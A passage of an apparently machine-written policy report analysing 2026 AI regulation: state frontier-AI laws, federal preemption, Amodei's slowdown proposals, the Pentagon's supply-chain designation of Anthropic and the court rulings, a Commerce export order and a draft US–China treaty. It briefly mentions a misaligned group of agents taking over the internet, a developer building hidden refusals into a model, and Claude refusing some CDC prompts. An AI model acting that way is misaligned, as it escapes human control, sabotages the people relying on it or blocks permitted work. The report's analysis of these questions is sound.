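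New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). For the smallest company it covers, the maximum first fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

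The New York and Illinois laws, like SB 53, mostly hold a company to rules it wrote itself. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but does not set those thresholds. The developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, as long as it explained why. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If other companies do the same, they could promise the public more than they commit to in the document that the state can enforce.

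New York came closer to setting a real limit. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would still have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, but developers would no longer have decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments as a condition of signing, and they removed the ban.

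The states have taken over punishment, one of the five decisions in a safety limit. Illinois has also given outside auditors a role in checking, but they audit a company against its own framework, so a company with a lax one could pass every year. The companies still choose their thresholds and decide when to stop.

The reporting deadlines may matter most. Developers have disclosed some incidents months late, and a state office that learns of an incident within days can warn others. The deadlines only help if the company notices the incident and it meets the legal definition.

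### Federal law and the attempt to override the states

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The Trump administration has put more effort into stopping state laws than into replacing them. The technology industry has wanted a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws for years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

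President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

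The administration has had some success without winning that argument. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

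In June, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed such a freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In its original form, it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

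On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would turn this ceiling into a floor, so that a state law would remain in force if it protected people better than the federal one. That test will be hard to apply. For example, if federal law required a yearly audit by a government-appointed auditor and a state required two a year by an auditor the developer picks, the state's audits would be more frequent but less independent, and a judge could reasonably rule either way.

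A good argument for a single national rule is that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for small companies. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave this warning at a debate on 1 December (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count covers AI bills in general, so it is weak evidence about the burden of frontier safety laws. At the same debate, Fiefia defended the states' right to legislate on fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But Fiefia wanted the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so the two disagreed less about safety limits than about preemption in general.

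Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) and could veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would have to win over 11 Republican senators and about 30 representatives. A federal limit in 2027 therefore probably depends on a bill that Trump will sign.

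### What the developers have asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

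Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and that the break-in had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do with more ability. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is a personal judgment, and Amodei's company sells AI.

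The essay proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating among democratic countries and their developers, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei preferred regulation covering every American frontier company, but he expected it to take time and wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

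The second part, published on 30 November, asks for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in full. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of a new model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or government-licensed testers would examine it for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. A regulator could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

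Amodei also wants developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could extend the wait, which is meant to keep people involved in a process that could otherwise accelerate out of their control. If every model had to wait 60 days before helping to build its successor, this step could happen at most six times a year. The maximum would be four with a 90-day wait, and it is 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic now observes. Developers could keep using older models during the wait, so their research would slow down but not stop. Amodei would probably exempt safety work, but the exemption would need careful wording because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

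An agency such as CAISSI, the government's AI safety body, would set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no figures. Congress would therefore leave the agency to make the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept.

Some critics find this too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests and reports would constrain companies, because a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would set a red line by banning AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Amodei rejects a ban or a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can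 build it safely.

### Who would gain and who would pay

Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry, or part of it, gains control of the rules that should restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire their regulation and benefit from it. In reply to Amodei's November essay, Sacks said that big developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

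The arithmetic supports Sacks if the law covers small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Which companies the law covers therefore matters more than almost anything else in this dispute.

Under the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, the duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and have either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year. Few start-ups would meet the revenue or spending condition. But in October David Sacks criticised a bill that Anthropic had drafted and that was circulating in Congress. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", because it classes models above 10^25 operations as frontier models (24/7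 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Sacks is right that the draft would burden companies far from the frontier if it lacks the financial condition. With that condition, the low computing threshold would do much less harm. Congress could settle the matter by writing the condition into the bill or by setting the threshold at 10^26 operations, as California and the FRONTIER Act do. Exempting small companies has a drawback, however. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

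The limits would also burden the leading companies, which would have to admit evaluators, delay the use of their best models and accept that an agency might block a product worth billions. A waiting period would not lengthen a leader's lead, either. If company A is three months ahead of company B and both must wait 90 days, A is still three months ahead. A would gain some protection, because B could no longer catch up by skipping the wait. A start-up with a better idea might also find it harder to overtake them both.

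Amodei's position on other laws is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. A company that wanted to use regulation as a shield would normally ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. Anthropic also supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which apply to it. None of this proves good motives, but lawmakers can judge the text of a bill without knowing why it was proposed.

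The companies that oppose limits have interests too. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted that slow approvals would let China win (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI stopped the plan by telephoning the president in August and arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. Nvidia has an interest in faster training because developers then buy more of its chips.

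Evaluators could be easier to capture than the regulator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the evaluator METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with a contract of that size has a reason not to upset the client, however honest its staff are. Bank examiners avoid this conflict because they work for the supervisor, not the bank. Dario Amodei's plan would allow either government employees or licensed private firms to do the evaluations. If Congress chooses private firms, the government should select and pay them, perhaps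 from a levy on the developers.

### Dividing the decisions

Legislatures have a better claim than companies to decide how safe an AI model must be, though companies know how to make it safer. In a mixed system, legislators set the acceptable level of risk in law, companies propose how to stay below it, and outsiders check whether they have succeeded. American aviation already divides safety work in much this way.

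| Decision | State laws in force or due in 2027 | Amodei's proposal | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Mostly the company | A federal agency, through its thresholds | The legislature |
| Which threshold represents that risk | The company | A federal agency | The company proposes, an agency approves |
| Whether the model crosses it | The company, with yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Government or licensed testers | Testers whom the company neither picks nor pays |
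| Whether to order a halt | The company | A federal agency | A federal agency |
| How to punish a breach | The state | The federal government | The federal government |

The invented model from the beginning of this report raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 9 in 10,000. Suppose Congress decides that no model may raise that chance by more than 1 in 10,000. The company can choose its own method, such as vetting customers, filtering dangerous questions or leaving some biology out of the training data. The company calculates that its safeguards remove 90 percent of the added risk, which leaves 0.9 in 10,000, just below the limit. An outside tester finds that they remove only 80 percent, which leaves 1.8 in 10,000, so the agency blocks the release. The company can dispute the measurement, but it can't change the limit.

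The evidence is not yet good enough to support such precise figures, and a difference of ten percentage points would be hard to detect. A first law would probably have to use a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which New York abandoned, along with capability thresholds that an agency could revise. The law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. The proposal from OpenAI's Altman and Brockman places it on the developer, so a model would be delayed if the evidence about its safety were unclear. If the agency had to prove danger instead, the same model would be allowed.

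A limit on each model also doesn't cap the total risk to the public. If ten companies each release a model that raises the risk by 0.9 in 10,000, and different attackers use each one, the combined increase is about 9 in 10,000. Every company has obeyed the rule, but the public faces as much risk as if one company had released the original model without safeguards. Somebody has to set a total limit and divide it among the developers, and a national government can do that only for the developers it can regulate.

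## Two conflicts between Anthropic and the US government in 2026

Anthropic and the US government clashed twice in 2026 over limits on Anthropic's models. In the first dispute, the Pentagon, a customer, wanted fewer limits than the company would accept. In the second, the Commerce Department imposed a limit Anthropic had not chosen. Someone who only wanted the strictest limit would side with the company in the first dispute and the government in the second.

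### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the commercial product. Its terms allowed uses such as offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon didn't treat those terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts, which neither side disputed, come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

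In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

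The company had a different reason for each exception. It believed that Claude could not yet run an autonomous weapon reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. That is a technical judgment that a developer is well placed to make.

Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Suppose an agency may lawfully read anything people post in public. With 100 analysts who each read 500 posts a day, it can cover 50,000 posts a day. A model could read every post and assemble a profile of each author. The law would be the same, but people would have lost the protection that came from the agency's shortage of staff. A legislature has a much better claim than a company to decide whether the law should restore that protection. But Congress had not decided, so a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would have settled the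 question in the Pentagon's favour.

### The orders of 27 February

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to early March. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei in person. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work if it didn't accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

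Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to impose so broad a ban, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

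Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. On 4 March Anthropic received notices under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the government's purchases of information technology. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

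Michael's memo gave several reasons for the designation:

- Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation.
- It had asked for a role in approving operational decisions.
- It had become hostile in the press.
- Its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

The first reason did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic showed that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government offered no contrary evidence. On the last point, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, but the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence or the ethics of the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

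The complaint about Anthropic's approval role was more serious. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. An officer can't run an air defence system that way. But the Pentagon would have needed to call only about uses that the contract prohibited, so it could have avoided the problem by using another vendor's model for them.

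### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the February orders and the designation under section 3252, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

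Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
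| Broadest act covered | "subvert" a system | "manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| When did Anthropic have a right to respond? | Before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |

Most of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups. A company that openly writes a restriction into its contract does not fit that description. Lin also found no reason to believe that Anthropic would secretly damage its product.

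The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that conclusion, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But section 4713 is worded more broadly. Katsas reasoned that a developer "manipulates" a model's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. They held that the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage" because of something Anthropic had trained into Claude, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

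This fear is more reasonable than the one in Michael's memo. By the time of the rulings, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, but argued that the company could build a hidden refusal into the next version before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version, but a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances would be hard to find. Katsas added that Claude had already refused tasks for government users more than once. The main example before Judge Lin was much less alarming. The ordinary commercial model had rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

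The majority's reading is too broad because it covers almost every supplier. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that ordinary software suppliers could also be supply-chain risks, because a supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills can "deny" the government access. If nearly every supplier qualifies, the statute no longer identifies the dangerous ones, and the defense secretary can choose whom to exclude.

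Henderson's dissent offers a way to avoid this. Section 4713 lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" before "or otherwise manipulate", and judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. A courthouse ban on "knives, guns and other objects", for example, would not cover handkerchiefs. Henderson would therefore limit "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", so it must have wanted a broader law. But that change explains who the law covers, not what they have to do. Henderson seems to have the better argument on the second question, because the majority's reading makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant.

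### Punishment for speech, or a failed negotiation

The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because they were looking at the same events. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing companies for criticising the government. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for this. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance" in their posts, and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose as it became hostile in the press. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years, while holding high clearances and receiving steady praise from its government customers.

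The D.C. Circuit found a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon kept seeking its business even after the company published articles calling for limits.

Both courts used the continuing negotiations as evidence. The D.C. Circuit saw them as a sign that the Pentagon didn't mind what Anthropic said. Lin thought they suggested that officials didn't believe they were dealing with a saboteur, and would have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

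The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a military caterer from buying it. Lin reviewed that wider order and the president's order to civilian agencies, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from Pentagon work. This may explain much of the difference between their rulings, and it makes Lin's finding of retaliation more convincing for the February orders than for the narrower exclusion.

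The judges also differed on whether the Pentagon could have taken a milder step. Both statutes require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and ending the contract was an obvious alternative. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The D.C. Circuit thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, and it accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system. It also noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But that is weak evidence that the designation did no harm, because a company can grow quickly and still lose the several billion dollars in 2026 revenue that Anthropic had told Lin the full set of restrictions could cost it.

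### What is still in force

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad legal importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take up this case too. The request was still pending in early December.

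In California, Lin made her order permanent and refused the government even a short delay, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In October, the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further developments in that case.

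For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Civilian agencies can use it again, and contractors can use it in their other work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed only one win to create legal risk for everyone who builds on Anthropic's models. A contractor that can't easily separate its military work from the rest may drop Claude altogether.

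### Should a vendor be able to refuse?

The government has a good argument that doesn't depend on either statute. Voters choose the president and Congress can restrict the armed forces, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

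The argument becomes stronger with more than one vendor. Suppose a missile defence system uses models from four companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses. Officers would have to know all four lists, and any company could change its list after a boardroom dispute. One company might object to autonomous weapons, as Anthropic does, and another to defending a particular ally. People who admire Anthropic's two exceptions might not want a company they distrust to have the same power.

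Anthropic can answer that it never asked for control of military policy. It declined to sell a product for two purposes, told the Pentagon so in advance, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. A company that makes sedatives can similarly refuse to sell them for executions without taking control of the justice system. Lin and both parties agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose a different vendor, so an elected government could have kept full control of military policy by ending the contract. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to do that much more than it supports penalizing Anthropic for refusing.

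Another problem with leaving these limits to the Pentagon is that it has a stake in the outcome, like a developer that writes its own safety framework. If it ruled out mass surveillance, it would lose a useful tool, and the benefit would go to the people under surveillance. "The state" is therefore too broad an answer to who should decide, because Congress has a stronger claim than the department that wants to use the model. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would exclude it, and that part of the dispute would end.

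Anthropic's refusal also shows how little one company can achieve alone. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February orders. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic had no say in them. Its red lines kept its own model out of two kinds of work, at considerable expense, but the Pentagon was still free to use other suppliers.

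### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had no choice but to comply, whereas in February it had been able to refuse the Pentagon's terms and sell to other customers.

A government should probably have some power of this kind, since its intelligence agencies may see a threat that the developer can't. A temporary halt can also be worth a large cost. If, to use invented figures, a suspension costs $1 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing $200 billion in damage, its expected benefit is $2 billion, so the order is justified even though it will probably prevent nothing. Outsiders therefore can't judge such an order by its results, because if nothing goes wrong afterwards, the order may have been wise, useless or a favour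 to a competitor. They have to look at the evidence and the standard the agency applied.

Export law is an awkward basis for limiting AI models. Congress wrote it for goods, software and technical knowledge that pass to foreign countries or foreign nationals. When a customer in Lagos uses Claude over the internet, the customer receives answers but the model's weights can stay on a server in Virginia, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported.

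A company also has fewer ways to challenge an export order in court. Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control law from that act. A developer could still claim that an order violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to win by showing only that the order was arbitrary.

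Even a court that sided with a company might rule too late to help it. The Pentagon case moved quickly, and Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the export order and a judge had acted just as fast, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the controls ended anyway.

Between February and June, the government treated Anthropic in several incompatible ways. In February Hegseth threatened to compel its services, and in March he declared it a security risk. On 17 April senior White House officials discussed working with Amodei on Mythos, and according to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. There may be good explanations, since departments have different jobs and a newer model can bring new dangers. But if an agency doesn't publish its criteria for imposing or lifting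 a limit, outsiders can't tell whether it is responding to new evidence or to a company's politics. A developer with friends in the White House could get its models back sooner than one without them, and both decisions would appear to be based on national security.

At about the same time, the government set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Congress has not made the review mandatory, though Amodei later proposed compulsory government testing. The review could prevent a model from being suspended after launch. But developers can decline it, and the most careless have the most reason to do so. On the other hand, after what happened in June, developers may not feel free to decline. In that case the review would work as an unofficial licence, without the published standard or right of appeal that normally come with one.

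### Fair procedure for a safety limit

The Pentagon was wrong to let the same official negotiate the contract and assess the risk. Michael spent three months negotiating with Amodei and then wrote the only analysis behind the designation. The department's rules for section 3252 call for a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors. An official who had not taken part in the negotiation might have reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic and the courts would have had more reason to believe it.

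Giving Anthropic a chance to respond first would also have helped. Lin found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could have corrected in a short meeting. The D.C. Circuit held that the matter was urgent enough for the Pentagon to act first and hear from the company afterwards. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. It may have needed that long to replace a tool already in its systems, and it could reasonably want to stop adding more of it at once. But a department that allows six months for removal can usually give the company a week to reply before it decides.

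Real emergencies need a faster process. A law could let an agency suspend a model immediately but make the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the agency defended it before an independent panel with access to secret evidence. The June order lasted 18 days, so the Commerce Department would have had to defend it once. The agency could keep the details of its tests confidential, since they might help an attacker, and still publish the threshold in general terms. For example, it could announce that a model able to break into well-defended systems without human help may be released only to vetted customers. A developer would then know before launch what it had to fix, and could complain if a rival's model exceeded the same threshold and stayed on sale.

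These rules would be worth having whether a company, an agency or Congress set the limit. OpenAI decides alone when its own pauses end, and the public has no right to see its reasons, just as Anthropic had no right to see the Pentagon's. But better procedure would not settle who gets a hearing. American law let Anthropic challenge the Pentagon in two courts, while users abroad who lost access to its models in June had no say in the decision.

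## Leaving the limits to the United States and China

The US government could suspend Anthropic's newest models in June because Anthropic is an American company. China's government has similar power over DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Almost no other government could order a leading developer to stop, so some people who want binding limits think the United States and China should agree on them first and bring in other countries later.

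### Why start with two countries

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. In the Korea Times article *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect puts the American share at about 75 percent, the Chinese share at 15 percent and the EU's at about 5 percent. The first two figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, and those in the research group Epoch AI's data for May 2025. Miailhe gives no source for the EU's share.

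A newer estimate is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces chips through customs records and puts 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Figures for China are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of known Chinese systems as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rent American chips in third countries. Even allowing for this undercount, no other country comes close to the United States or China.

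A small group should also find it easier to agree. Suppose each country has a 95 percent chance of accepting a given text and decides independently. Two countries would both accept about 90 percent of the time, but fifty would all accept only about 8 percent. The real advantage is probably smaller, since a treaty can take effect without every country's signature, and the United States and China disagree with each other more than most pairs of countries do.

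### A treaty with two governments in charge

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, develop this idea most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary on each article. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity, and they want to halt work toward it, possibly for decades. Readers who think the danger is smaller will find these limits far too strict, but governments could use many of the same methods to enforce milder ones.

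Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to found a coalition and then use their influence, and sanctions if necessary, to bring in nearly every other country.

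The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep their chips in a facility open to inspectors.

Together, these two rules would slow down anyone cheating with one small hidden cluster. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. But each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what once took 9 × 10^24. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, which is probably its most controversial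 provision.

An Executive Council governs the treaty and can act only if all its members agree. Its first members are the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work under a director-general whom the council appoints. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

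Each country would have 120 days to list its large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Before a training run that needs approval could start, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. Officials from the two countries would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to people who report violations. Both governments would keep using their own satellites and spies.

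The procedure for suspected secret sites is much weaker. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call from the council, but the council can make that call only by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the treaty. Against each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence and threats. As a last resort, the draft lets any member with credible evidence act alone, by means that include sabotage and military strikes. But a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, which makes the threat hard to believe.

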